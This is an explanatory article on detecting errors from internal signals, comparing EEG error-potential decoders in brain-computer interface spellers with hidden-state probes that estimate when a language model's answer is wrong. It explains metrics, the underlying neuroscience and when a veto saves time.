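# Monitoring a system by its own internal error signals, in brain-computer interfaces and in language models

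## What it means to monitor a system by its internal error signals

Monitoring a system by its internal error signals means watching its internal activity, as well as its finished output, for signs of a mistake, and acting on those signs. Researchers have worked on this since about 2000 for brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which turn recorded brain activity into commands for a device. More recently, researchers have tried something similar with language models, the neural networks behind chatbots.

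A typical BCI of this kind is a speller, a program for people who cannot use their hands to type. *Online detection of error-related potentials boosts the performance of mental typewriters* (Schmidt, Blankertz and Treder, 2012) describes a speller that shows groups of letters, and then single letters, one after another in the centre of a screen while the user waits for the right one. The program infers the user's choice from brain activity and sometimes picks the wrong letter. It displays its pick for one second. A classifier then checks the user's EEG (electroencephalography, a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp) for the response that follows when a person perceives an error. If the classifier finds that response, a red X appears over the letter, the program cancels the selection, and the letters start to appear again, all without the user pressing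 anything.

When a language model gets a trivia question wrong, its answer may read exactly like a right one. But the network computes thousands of numbers for every word, and a small classifier can learn to estimate from those numbers whether the answer is wrong. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, read them at the line break after the answer. A program could use such an estimate to withhold the answer.

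Both monitors have the same four parts: a signal, a decoder, a threshold and an action. The signal is a set of scalp voltages in the speller and a set of numbers from inside the network in the language model. The decoder turns the signal into a single score. The monitor raises a flag when the score is above the threshold, which somebody has to choose. Schmidt and colleagues set theirs so that the monitor would flag at most 5% of correct selections. The action is whatever follows the flag. In a BCI it is usually a veto, which cancels the selection. In a language model it may be abstention (withholding the answer) or escalation (passing the case to a stronger model, a slower check or a person).

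The parallel is imperfect because the speller's error signal comes from a person who knows which letter they wanted. The machine lacks that information, so the signal is internal only if the system includes the user. When a language model works alone, any error signal has to come from the same network that produced the answer.

### Errors and anomalies

An error signal indicates that an output is probably wrong, while an anomaly signal indicates that a case is unlike the normal ones. People often substitute one for the other, but a model can be wrong on a normal case, such as an ordinary trivia question, and right on an anomalous one, such as a sum written in a script that was rare in its training data.

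Machine learning has separate names for these tasks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "misclassification detection" to mean finding wrong predictions on the kind of data the model trained on. Anomaly detection means finding data points that depart from normal patterns, and the closely related out-of-distribution detection means finding inputs from outside the categories in the training data. An anomaly detector typically learns from normal cases alone, whereas an error decoder needs labelled mistakes. Where mistakes are rare or nobody has recorded them, a designer may have to rely on an anomaly score, which measures how far an input or internal state lies from those seen in normal operation.

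Problems arise when a designer treats a model's uncertainty as a measure of how unfamiliar an input is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs. It may label an airplane "dog" with high confidence because the picture contains some feature that separates dogs from cats. A monitor that checks only for uncertainty would then miss the airplane, even though the classifier never trained on airplanes. The same monitor could flag a blurred photograph of a cat, because the classifier is unsure of the label despite having trained on cats. Measuring how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal features is not always reliable either, because learning to separate cats from dogs doesn't require features that distinguish airplanes from both.

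Brain signals raise the same ambiguity. Errors are rare in most experiments, so a response that follows errors could partly be a response to surprise. *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN*, a paper on the brain's reactions to correct and wrong responses, describes unexpectedness and badness as confounded in such experiments. Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014), in *Errare machinale est*, list rarity among the possible confounds for BCIs. A decoder that had learned to detect surprise would appear to work in a laboratory where only the errors are surprising. With a real user, it might also cancel a correct letter that the user did not expect the machine to get right.

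### How a BCI reads the brain

When a neuron receives input from other neurons, the voltage in its branches changes slightly. One neuron's changes are far too weak to measure through the skull, so EEG records the sum over very many neurons that are active together. EEG can time events to the millisecond but is much worse at locating them. *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity*, a short review of recording methods, puts EEG's spatial resolution at 10 to 20 millimetres. Eye movements and muscle activity also contaminate the signal.

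A BCI records brain activity and then processes the recording. *Brain-computer interface* (Jain, Raveendran and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system first cleans the signal, then extracts a few features that vary reliably with what the user intends, and finally translates those features into a command. Seeing the result changes the user's brain activity, which closes the loop.

Many spellers rely on event-related potentials, changes in voltage at a fixed delay after some event. The best known is the P300, a positive deflection about 300 milliseconds after a rare or relevant stimulus, such as the flash of the letter the user is waiting for. The error potential (ErrP) is the response to perceiving an error, whether one's own or a machine's. When the interface misreads the user's intention, researchers call the response an interaction error potential.

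*Neural Correlates of Burnout Syndrome Based on Electroencephalography (EEG)* (2025) puts these deflections at 1 to 20 microvolts, so small that researchers normally average hundreds of noisy recordings to see their shape. A speller can do some averaging when choosing letters, because it can flash each letter several times, but it cannot do this for errors. In the speller described in *Online Detection of P300 and Error Potentials in a BCI Speller* (Dal Seno, Matteucci and Mainardi, 2010), each letter takes 60 flashes, but the chosen letter appears only once, which gives the system one chance to detect the user's reaction. The monitor therefore depends on single-trial decoding, which means deciding from one stretch of recording, without averaging, whether an error response is present.

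The decoder can be simple. Schmidt and colleagues averaged the voltage at each of 57 electrodes within each of about five time windows after the letter appeared, which gave about 285 numbers. Their classifier multiplied each number by a learned weight and added up the results.

### How a language model produces an answer, and where a probe reads it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats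 the computation. Under greedy decoding it always picks the most probable token, here "all".

The token log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token it produced. For "all" it is ln 0.44, or about −0.82, and a value closer to zero means a more probable token. The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum over its tokens, so longer answers tend to score lower unless the sum is divided by their length. Log-probabilities need the least extra computation of any signal, since the model already calculates them. But they measure how probable the wording was, so a true answer that could be worded in five ways may get a low value, and a popular misconception may get a high one.

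The model computes these probabilities by passing the text through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Each token position has its own vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer adds to that vector, partly by drawing on the vectors of earlier positions (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a hidden state just after an answer can draw on the question and the complete answer, but one at the answer's first word cannot reflect the rest of it.

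A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that learns to read some property from hidden states. In the notation of *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a linear probe has the form

score = σ(w · r + b)

where r is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, b is a single learned number, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. Apart from the squeezing, this is the same computation as the speller's: multiply by weights and add.

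Training requires examples with known outcomes. *LUMOS* (2026), a paper on how models acquire factual knowledge, pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, feeds each question-answer pair to the model, and takes the hidden state at the last token. It fits a separate probe for every layer and keeps the one that does best on questions set aside for that choice. This probe gives a correctness score, and subtracting it from 1 gives an error score.

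A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information correlated with whether the model is right or wrong, but not that the model uses that information. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) therefore calls probing correlational. This limit may not matter much for a monitor, as long as the correlation holds where the monitor is used. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares hidden states with surface features, such as answer length and token confidence, to test whether a probe adds anything to what is visible from outside. If the surface features work equally well, the monitor doesn't need access to the hidden states.

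Kumaran and colleagues make this question more precise with a distinction from decision neuroscience. In a first-order system, one signal both selects the answer and supplies the confidence in it. A second-order signal evaluates the answer and is partly independent of the process that produced it. They compare this to how a person who fails to recall a name may still recognise that the name they came up with is wrong. Token log-probability is first-order, and they argue that it gives no basis for detecting errors, because greedy decoding by definition chooses the answer with the highest confidence.

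That claim is right for a single question but too strong across many. A top token with a probability of 0.35 is a less reliable pick than one with 0.98, and a monitor can flag it for that reason alone. A first-order signal misses confident mistakes, so a second-order signal would have to catch them. In the speller, the user already supplies a second-order signal.

### How to measure a monitor

Suppose that a system gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and that a monitor flags 24. The numbers are invented.

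| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Correct answers | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The hit rate is the share of errors that the monitor flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it wrongly flags, 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of flags that mark actual errors, 16 of 24, or 67%. Accuracy is less useful because a monitor that never flagged anything would still classify 80 of the 100 answers correctly, compared with 88 for this one.

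Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. Suppose the system improves until only 2% of its answers are wrong, while the monitor's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. Among 1,000 answers, the monitor now catches 16 of the 20 errors and flags 98 of the 980 correct answers. Precision drops to 14%, so about six flags in seven are false.

Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, because the monitor catches more errors but also interrupts more correct answers. To compare decoders without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots hit rate against false-alarm rate at every threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a monitor scores a random error above a random correct case. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Papers that score correctness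 instead of error reverse the definition, which leaves the number unchanged.

Given only the table, the AUROC could lie anywhere from 0.72 to 0.98. The 20 wrong and 80 correct answers form 1,600 pairs of a wrong and a correct answer. In 1,152 of these pairs the monitor flagged only the wrong answer, which is the right order, and in 32 it flagged only the correct one. In the other 416, both answers fall on the same side of the threshold, so their order depends on their scores, which the table does not include. Similarly, the AUROC alone does not determine how many errors a monitor catches at the false-alarm rate its users can tolerate.

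The sensitivity index d′ (read "d prime") summarises performance at one threshold in a single number, assuming that the scores of wrong and correct answers form two bell curves of equal width. It measures the distance between the curves' centres in standard deviations. The formula is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into the matching position on a standard bell curve. For the table this gives 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12. A d′ of 0 means that the monitor cannot distinguish errors from correct answers. If the assumption holds, 2.12 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.93.

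A monitor is well calibrated if its scores are accurate as probabilities, so that about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% chance of being wrong are in fact wrong. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups the cases by score and averages the gap between predicted and actual error rates, weighted by group size. If the monitor in the table had given each of its 24 flagged answers a 90% chance of being wrong, the gap for that group would be 23 percentage points, since only 67% were wrong. AUROC would not reveal this error because it depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. Calibration matters for a rule such as "escalate whenever the answer is more likely wrong than right", but not for "escalate the riskiest tenth", which uses only the order.

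## How the brain responds to an error and how EEG decoders detect it

Psychologists knew about error potentials for about a decade before anyone looked for them in a BCI. In the early 1990s, the groups of Michael Falkenstein and William Gehring recorded EEG while volunteers made quick button-press choices. In a common version, the flanker task, a person reports the direction of the middle arrow in a row while the arrows around it sometimes point the other way. Under time pressure people press the wrong button fairly often, and they usually realise it at once.

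About 50 to 100 milliseconds after a person presses the wrong button, the voltage over the front and centre of the scalp dips, according to Chavarriaga and colleagues. Researchers call this dip the error-related negativity (ERN). A slower positive wave, the error positivity (Pe), follows further back on the head, between about 200 and 500 milliseconds after the press. The Pe tends to be larger when people are aware of their mistake. The ERN's dependence on awareness is less clear, and Fu, Sajad and colleagues (2023) note in *Neurophysiological mechanisms of error monitoring in human and non-human primates* that it can follow errors people do not notice.

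In other experiments, people learn of a bad outcome only from external feedback, as when a gambler sees a loss on a screen. A similar dip, called the feedback-related negativity (FRN), appears 200 to 300 milliseconds after the feedback. It takes longer to appear after its trigger than the ERN does, presumably because the gambler first has to see and interpret the screen. People also produce such responses when they watch another person or a machine make a mistake.

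This left open what happens when a person makes the right choice and the machine carries it out wrongly. Schalk and colleagues, in *EEG-based communication* (2000), worked with people who had learned to steer a cursor by changing the strength of two brain rhythms, mu and beta. They compared the EEG just after the cursor selected the right target with the EEG just after it selected a wrong one. The four users showed an error potential after wrong selections, though only in averages over many trials.

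When a user controls a BCI with brain rhythms, a wrong move may be the user's own failure to produce the right rhythm. Ferrez and Millán avoided this ambiguity in *You Are Wrong!* (2005) by using manual control. Three volunteers pressed a left or right key to send a simulated robot to one side of a room, and a progress bar showed each step. On 20% of steps, the program moved the bar the wrong way, so the error was clearly the machine's. The averaged EEG dipped about 270 milliseconds after the wrong step appeared and rose between 350 and 450 milliseconds, although one volunteer lacked the sharp dip. Ferrez and Millán named this response the interaction error potential. Its shape resembled the response to a person's own mistakes, but its timing was closer to the response to feedback.

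Ferrez and Millán described the response in more detail in a 2008 follow-up, *Error-Related EEG Potentials Generated During Simulated Brain–Computer Interaction*. Researchers usually display the effect as a difference waveform, the average response to errors minus the average response to correct actions. For interaction errors, it has a small positive peak about 200 milliseconds after the feedback, a larger negative one at about 250 and a still larger positive one at about 320. These times depend partly on equipment. Schmidt and colleagues measured a delay of about 70 milliseconds before a letter appeared on their monitor, and filtering a recording can also shift the peaks. A constant delay doesn't harm a decoder that trains and runs on the same equipment, but it complicates comparisons between laboratories.

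### What the response reflects

Researchers have explained the ERN as a sign of conflict between responses, a sign that an outcome was worse than expected, or the result of comparing the intended action with the actual one. The choice matters for BCIs because not all of these explanations could apply to a machine's mistake.

On the conflict account, the ERN appears when two incompatible responses are active together. Someone who has pressed left too early is still processing the arrow, and the growing urge to press right conflicts with the action already under way. The brain would not need to know separately which response was correct. Recordings from patients who have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons provide evidence against the simplest form of this idea. Fu and colleagues report that the neurons that signal conflict while a choice is still open are different from the neurons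 that signal errors. Some neurons also respond after a correct choice if it involved a lot of conflict, and nobody yet knows how much they contribute to the ERN measured on the scalp.

The reward account treats the ERN as a prediction error, the difference between the outcome a person expected and the one they got. On this account, midbrain neurons that release dopamine respond when an outcome is worse than expected and influence the frontal cortex, where the ERN arises. This would explain both the ERN and the FRN. But in one frontal area of macaques, the supplementary eye field, the neurons that respond to errors are distinct from those that respond to gaining or losing a reward, and only the error neurons predict the size of the ERN. This separation is less clear in the neighbouring middle cingulate cortex, where many error neurons also respond when an expected reward fails to arrive. Fu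 and colleagues suggest recording from the frontal cortex and the dopamine neurons at the same time. If the dopamine neurons fired first after an error, that would support the reward account.

*The Error-Related Negativity, Self-Monitoring, and Consciousness* presents the comparison account, in which the anterior cingulate cortex compares an unconscious representation of the ongoing action with a conscious representation of the intended one. Fu and colleagues propose a similar mechanism, in which the frontal cortex receives a copy of the motor command and compares it with a prediction of the action that would have served the goal. This comparison does not have to wait for sensory feedback from the hand.

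This account predicts more directly than the other two that losing the copy should abolish the ERN, while losing sensation should not. Patients with damage to the parts of the thalamus that probably relay the copy have no ERN and are poor at detecting their errors. A patient who had lost sensory feedback from the body had a largely normal ERN. Both findings fit the prediction, although the second comes from a single person. The timing also fits, since error neurons are most active about 100 milliseconds after the movement and respond before any outside feedback arrives.

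An experiment with skilled typists separated typing errors from errors shown on the screen. The researchers secretly corrected some of the typists' real mistakes and inserted mistakes into some correctly typed words. The typists took responsibility for both the corrections and the inserted mistakes, but they slowed down only after their real mistakes, even when the screen no longer showed them. Their typing speed apparently depended on one error signal and their conscious judgement on another.

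A comparison of motor commands explains slips of the finger well, but it probably doesn't explain the interaction error potential, because a speller's user has made no wrong movement and first learns of the mistake from the letter on the screen. A violated expectation seems a better explanation. Chavarriaga and colleagues favour it for error potentials in general, but caution that it is unclear how far the responses to slips, feedback and machine errors share underlying processes. Estimates from scalp recordings place the source of all three responses in or near the anterior cingulate cortex, but many different arrangements of sources inside the head can produce the same scalp voltages.

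If the strength of the error signal depends on what the user expects of the machine, a user who has come to expect mistakes may react less to each one.

### Decoding a single response

To train a decoder, researchers need labelled recordings of a person's responses to both correct and wrong actions. Responses to errors are harder to collect. The speller that Schmidt and colleagues used shows only about four selections a minute, most of them correct, so they built a faster calibration task. A small arrow rotated in the centre of the screen, and the volunteer pressed a key when it pointed at the wanted group of letters. On 15% of trials the program deliberately selected the item on the opposite side of the circle, an error too large for volunteers to mistake for their own bad timing. The selection appeared one second after the key press so that muscle activity from the press would not contaminate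 the response. The task produced an average of 335 usable trials per person, including 52 errors.

The next step is to remove irrelevant parts of the signal. Error potentials are slow waves, so most researchers filter out everything above 10 or 20 Hz. They also subtract the average voltage just before the event (over 200 milliseconds in the speller) so that slow drifts do not look like responses. Many then keep only one or two electrodes near the top of the head and a window from about 200 to 600 milliseconds after the event. Ferrez and Millán used half a second of signal from each of two electrodes, starting 150 milliseconds after the feedback. At 128 samples per second, that gave 128 numbers per trial.

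Schmidt and colleagues used 57 electrodes and searched from 150 to 900 milliseconds. At 100 samples per second, that gives 75 samples per electrode, or 4,275 numbers per trial, which is far too many to learn from with 52 errors. They therefore looked for the periods in which the voltages after errors and after correct selections differed most, measured by the squared correlation between the voltage and the trial's label, with the sign of the difference kept. An automatic search selected five intervals, which the experimenter could adjust. Averaging each electrode's voltage within each interval left 57 × 5 = 285 numbers, which form the feature vector, x.

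To combine these numbers, Schmidt and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis with shrinkage, which in its standard form computes the weights as

w = Σ̃⁻¹(μ_error − μ_correct)

where μ_error and μ_correct are the average feature vectors of the two kinds of trial, and Σ̃ is an estimate of the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies from trial to trial and how much the features vary together. The score is the weighted sum w · x.

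The formula includes the covariance matrix because much of the noise in EEG is common to many electrodes. Suppose that electrode A picks up an error response of 2 microvolts, electrode B picks up none, and both carry noise with a standard deviation of 5 microvolts and a correlation of 0.8. Electrode A alone gives a d′ of 2/5 = 0.40. The formula gives A a weight of 0.22 and B a weight of −0.18. Subtracting part of B's signal removes noise that it shares with A, which raises d′ to 0.67.

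With 285 features, however, the covariance matrix has 40,755 separate entries, and 335 trials are too few to estimate them well. By chance, some combinations of electrodes will appear to have almost no noise. The formula then gives those combinations enormous weights, and the decoder fails on new data. Shrinkage counters this by replacing the measured matrix Σ̂ with a compromise:

Σ̃ = (1 − γ)Σ̂ + γνI

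In this formula, I is the identity matrix, ν is the average variance of the features and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The decoder uses the measured correlations unchanged when γ = 0, and when γ = 1 it ignores them and weights each feature only by the difference between the two averages. In the two-electrode example, setting γ to 0.5 would halve the size of B's weight relative to A's, from 0.8 to 0.4. Software usually calculates a suitable γ from the training data.

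The last choice is the threshold. With about 283 correct calibration trials and a 5% limit on false alarms, about 14 trials determine its value. In use, the false-alarm rate came close to 10% for two of the eleven participants. A threshold set in calibration fails when the scores later shift.

The scores shifted between the calibration task and the speller. Schmidt and colleagues trained a second decoder on selections made by the speller, using a training set of similar size (301 trials with 66 errors on average). The mean AUROC was 0.79 for the decoder trained on the calibration task and 0.90 for the one trained on the speller. The first decoder did not improve significantly when the researchers applied it to later parts of the session, so the difference was not due to users producing clearer signals over time. The brain's response also differed between the tasks. The positive wave peaked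 after 650 milliseconds in calibration and after 380 milliseconds in the speller, where it was also much larger.

A gap of 0.11 in AUROC makes a large difference at a low false-alarm rate. If the scores form two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.79 catches about 31% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and one with an AUROC of 0.90 catches about 57%.

### How accurate the decoders are

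Ferrez and Millán's first decoder recognised 79.9% of the errors and 82.4% of the correct steps, averaged over their three volunteers. This showed that single-trial decoding was possible, but at the experiment's error rate of 20%, about 47% of the flags from a monitor using this decoder would be false alarms.

Chavarriaga and colleagues found in their 2014 review that studies often reported accuracies between 70 and 80%. One experiment with the flanker task reached 91% in detecting people's own slips. Accuracy is hard to compare between studies with different error rates. Schmidt and colleagues reported a mean accuracy of 89.1%, but a monitor that never flagged anything would have scored about 79% on the same data. Many later studies instead report balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of errors and of correct actions that are recognised. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%,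 however rare the errors are. Ferrez and Millán's figures give a balanced accuracy of 81%.

*Single trial detection of error-related potentials in brain-machine interfaces* (Yasemin, 2022) tested whether differences between studies come from their decoding methods by running 120 combinations of methods on the same 11 datasets. The methods came from studies that had detected error potentials online with a balanced accuracy of at least 75%. The combinations' accuracy ranged from 57.72% to 72.98%, so none reached that threshold. The published successes may therefore have depended partly on favourable tasks, cooperative participants or luck.

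The best combination used a learned weighting of the electrodes, kept the features that differed most between errors and correct actions, and classified them with a shrinkage discriminant of the kind described above. A poor choice of method could lower accuracy by 15 percentage points. But accuracy also rose with the signal-to-noise ratio of the recordings, and Yasemin concluded that it depends heavily on the user's task and signal quality. A laboratory that already has a sensible decoder may therefore benefit more from a clearer error response than from a more sophisticated algorithm.

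By contrast, Ferracuti, Casadei and colleagues report that a new way of combining electrodes raised accuracy to 0.92, compared with 0.72 for single electrodes and 0.75 for an established spatial filter, all with the same classifier. Their reported sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.81 are consistent with that accuracy only if the positive class made up about four fifths of the trials. Most trials in a typical experiment are correct, so the positive class was probably the correct trials, which would mean the decoder caught about 81% of the errors, not 95%. That would still be a very good result, but it would be more convincing if the method kept its lead across datasets as varied as Yasemin's.

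### What else a decoder might pick up

A decoder learns whatever separates the two sets of trials, which may include more than the perception of an error, such as eye movements. The eye acts like a small battery, so its rotation changes the voltage at nearby electrodes. If a user wants the cursor to go left and it goes right, the eyes may follow it, and a decoder could learn to detect that movement. Researchers can guard against this by placing targets equally often on each side. The speller avoids most of the problem by showing every letter in the same place. Schmidt and colleagues also trained a separate decoder on each electrode and found that decoders for electrodes near the eyes performed close to chance, while those for electrodes at the top of the head did best. The studies that checked generally found that eye movements had little influence on the decoded signal.

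Rarity is a harder confound to rule out. Two experiments with step-by-step cursors addressed it by raising the error rate to 50% and 40%. At 50%, errors are as common as correct steps. Similar responses still appeared, though they were smaller. Chavarriaga and colleagues conclude that rarity affects the size of the response but cannot alone explain why it occurs. The smaller response is a problem for monitoring because the signal is weakest for the users who would benefit most from it, those whose BCIs make the most mistakes.

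Experiments without artificial errors produce few examples of errors for training a decoder. In one study, nine people typed numbers that a computer dictated and mistyped between 0.42% and 3.58% of them. Decoders trained on these data had a balanced accuracy of only about 60%. Even at the usual error rate of 20%, a classifier is trained on four correct trials for every error, which may bias it towards answering "correct". This could be one reason decoders often recognise correct actions more reliably than errors. In an experiment with vibrating stimulators on the torso, decoders recognised about 70% of correct trials but only about 50% of errors. Giving errors more weight in training can reduce the imbalance, but it doesn't add the variety that more recorded errors would.

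### Attention, workload and boredom

People in a laboratory usually only watch for the machine's next move, whereas outside it they might also be steering a wheelchair or holding a cup. Yasuhara and Nambu (2025), in *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control*, analysed data from 25 people who tried to move a cursor by imagining clenching a hand. At the same time, they held a board and kept a ball on it from rolling out of a marked area. The ball was either light rubber or heavy metal, and in a third condition there was no ball. The cursor moved the wrong way on 30% of trials, regardless of what the person imagined.

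Balancing a ball did not weaken the error response as the researchers had expected. The positive wave after errors averaged 11.4 microvolts without a ball and 10.9 with the heavy one, a difference well within the noise. But the average balanced accuracy of decoding fell from 67.6% without a ball to 67.0% with the light ball and 61.3% with the heavy one. One possible reason is that balancing adds noise that averaging removes but that remains in single trials.

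Yasuhara and Nambu recommend designing decoders with the user's workload in mind, because a decoder trained without a ball reached only 60.7% on the heavy-ball trials. Their results give limited support to the idea that training under load would solve the problem, since a decoder trained on the heavy-ball trials did only 0.6 points better. The fall from 67.6% to 61.3% was not statistically significant in their pairwise tests, and after exclusions each condition contained only about 28 errors per person. They also discarded trials in which the ball rolled out of its area or the arm muscles tensed too much, which a monitor in daily use could not do.

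Purely mental work appears to have a clearer effect. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) describes an experiment in which people controlled a robot arm while doing mental arithmetic. The arm stopped unexpectedly on a third of trials, and the response to these stops was smaller when the arithmetic was harder. In another experiment, people explored a large virtual maze with a robot that sometimes took the wrong direction. Some of them became bored in the second half, and their error responses shrank. Boredom may be a bigger problem for a monitor than mental work, because users have little reason to keep watching a system that rarely makes mistakes.

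### Differences between people, days and tasks

Decoder performance varies widely between people. In the speller, the AUROC of the decoder trained on the calibration task ranged from 0.62 to 0.95 across participants. For the participant with the highest score, the decoder trained on the speller reached 0.99, but its training set contained just two errors because the speller was choosing correctly about 99% of the time. An AUROC based on so few errors is a poor guide to how the decoder would perform over a longer period. Researchers have tried to shorten calibration by borrowing data from other users, but how well this works depends on how closely those users' responses resemble the new user's.

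A person's response is fairly stable over long periods. Decoders in two studies performed as well several months after calibration as at first, and Iwane, Sobolewski and colleagues (2023), in *EEG error-related potentials encode magnitude of errors and individual perceptual thresholds*, also report successful transfer between sessions. They found that the response varies with the size of the error and with how finely the person can perceive it, so a monitor may fail to detect small deviations that its user barely notices. However, Ferrez and Millán show one volunteer's average response changing visibly between two series recorded six minutes apart. For this reason they always tested their decoder on a series it had not trained on.

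People produce error potentials in many settings. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, a review, includes experiments in virtual reality and one in which people judged a robot arm's movements by their own subjective criteria. Another team recorded similar responses under altered gravity on parabolic flights. But the timing of the response can change from task to task. When six people watched a cursor, a simulated robot arm and a real one, their responses had much the same shape and size but peaked at different times. A decoder with fixed time windows would then measure the wrong part of the signal. Decoders can instead measure the strength of the theta rhythm (4 to 8 Hz), which rises after errors, rather than the exact waveform. In an offline test on six people, decoders using this feature lost less accuracy between tasks.

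Whether the person is in control also affects how easily errors can be detected. Poole and Lee (2023), in *Error-related Potential Variability*, recorded nine people with an inexpensive four-electrode headset. In one task, a square moved towards a goal and went the wrong way on 20% of steps. The other task was a game of steering a circle past obstacles, and collisions counted as errors. Each person first watched a computer play and then played themselves. Errors were easier to detect when people were playing, which agrees with earlier findings that onlookers produce smaller responses. Moving a decoder to a different task, or between watching and playing, typically lowered balanced accuracy by at least 5 to 8 points.

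The decoder trained on people playing the obstacle game did best on its own data but transferred badly, even to data from people watching the same game. Poole and Lee suspect that it had adapted to an unusually distinct response. The game's design may also have contributed, because a collision froze the picture for a second and turned the player's circle red. The decoder could have learned the brain's reaction to the freeze or the colour, neither of which occurs in the task with the square. A decoder calibrated on a task with visually striking errors may score well in testing but detect errors poorly in later use.

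These differences help explain the wide range of results with robots. Achanccaray and colleagues found 13 articles on error potentials in human-robot collaboration, with average detection accuracies from 54% to 87.2%. The lowest figure comes from only two participants, who supervised a robot arm as it selected targets for drilling. The highest comes from experiments in which a robot learned to interpret a person's gestures. Accuracy was 78.6% with a simulated wheelchair and about 60% with a robot arm moving along a line. All 13 articles describe laboratory work, and in most the researchers programmed the robot to make mistakes on 20 to 35% of trials. A robot suitable for a factory or a home would have to err far less often, and its user would probably pay less attention to each movement.

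## Cancelling wrong selections with scalp EEG

When the decoder flags an error, the simplest response is to veto the selection and have the user repeat it, as in the speller of Schmidt and colleagues. If the action has already changed something, such as the position of a cursor, the interface can undo it. The interface can also substitute the option it had ranked second. This saves the user a repeat but makes false alarms more harmful, because they replace a correct letter with a wrong one that the user has to delete, instead of only requiring the user to repeat a selection.

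Substitution is safest when there are only two options, because if one is wrong the other must be right. Parra and colleagues (2003) applied it to people's own mistakes in the flanker task. Chavarriaga and colleagues report that automatically reversing the flagged key presses lowered the error rate for five of the seven participants, with an average reduction of about 21%.

Users still need a way to correct mistakes themselves, because the monitor misses some. In the speller of Schmidt and colleagues, users can select a symbol to go back if the program picked the wrong group of letters, or a backspace to delete a wrong letter. They have to make these corrections with the same unreliable interface that made the mistake, so a missed error can lead to further errors.

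### When a veto saves time

Suppose that a speller makes the right selection with probability p and that every selection takes the same time. A correct letter moves the text one step closer to completion. A wrong letter moves it one step back, because the user has to delete it before going on. The backspace is a selection like any other, so it also succeeds with probability p, and when it fails it adds another wrong letter. Each selection therefore moves the user one step forward with probability p and one step back with probability 1 − p. The average progress per selection is

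p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

At p = 0.7, ten selections produce four finished letters on average. At p = 0.5 the user gets nowhere.

Now add a monitor with hit rate h and false-alarm rate f. A vetoed selection leaves the text as it was. The text advances only when the selection is correct and the monitor lets it through, and it goes backwards only when the selection is wrong and the monitor misses the error. The average progress becomes

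p(1 − f) − (1 − p)(1 − h)

Subtracting 2p − 1 from this gives h(1 − p) − fp, so the veto speeds up spelling only if

h(1 − p) > fp

The left side is the share of all selections that are wrong and that the monitor catches, and the right side is the share that are correct but that it cancels. The veto therefore saves time when the monitor's precision, the fraction of its flags that are true, is above 50%. The two sides are equal at p = h/(h + f).

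For a monitor that catches 70% of errors and cancels 5% of correct selections, the break-even point is 0.7/0.75, or about 0.93.

| Selection accuracy p | Progress without veto | Progress with veto |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.325 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.575 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.825 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.8875 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.9375 |

This monitor helps inaccurate spellers most. It would make some unusable spellers usable, because it lowers the accuracy needed to make any progress from 50% to 24%. It slightly hinders a speller that is right 95% of the time.

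The condition can also be stated in terms of accuracy. The monitor classifies a share p(1 − f) + (1 − p)h of all selections correctly, which exceeds p exactly when h(1 − p) > fp. So a veto saves time only if the monitor's plain accuracy is higher than the speller's. We can judge many published decoders from these two numbers.

The derivation assumes that the monitor adds no time to a selection, that h and f don't change with p, and that one successful backspace repairs a mistake. Real systems violate all three assumptions. If a missed error sets the user back k steps instead of one, the condition becomes kh(1 − p) > fp, and the veto remains useful at higher accuracies. With k = 2, the break-even point in the example rises from 0.93 to about 0.97. A rule for when a language model should abstain takes the penalty for a wrong answer into account in much the same way.

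Substitution also depends on s, the probability that the second choice is right when the first is wrong. A successful substitution turns a step back into a step forward, so it gains two steps where a veto would gain one. A false alarm loses two steps, so the average gain is 2hs(1 − p) − 2fp. In the example with p = 0.7, substitution beats the veto only if s is above about 0.58, which is hard to reach with a speller that has 30 symbols. When there are only two options, s is 1, so substitution gains twice as much as a veto and has the same break-even point.

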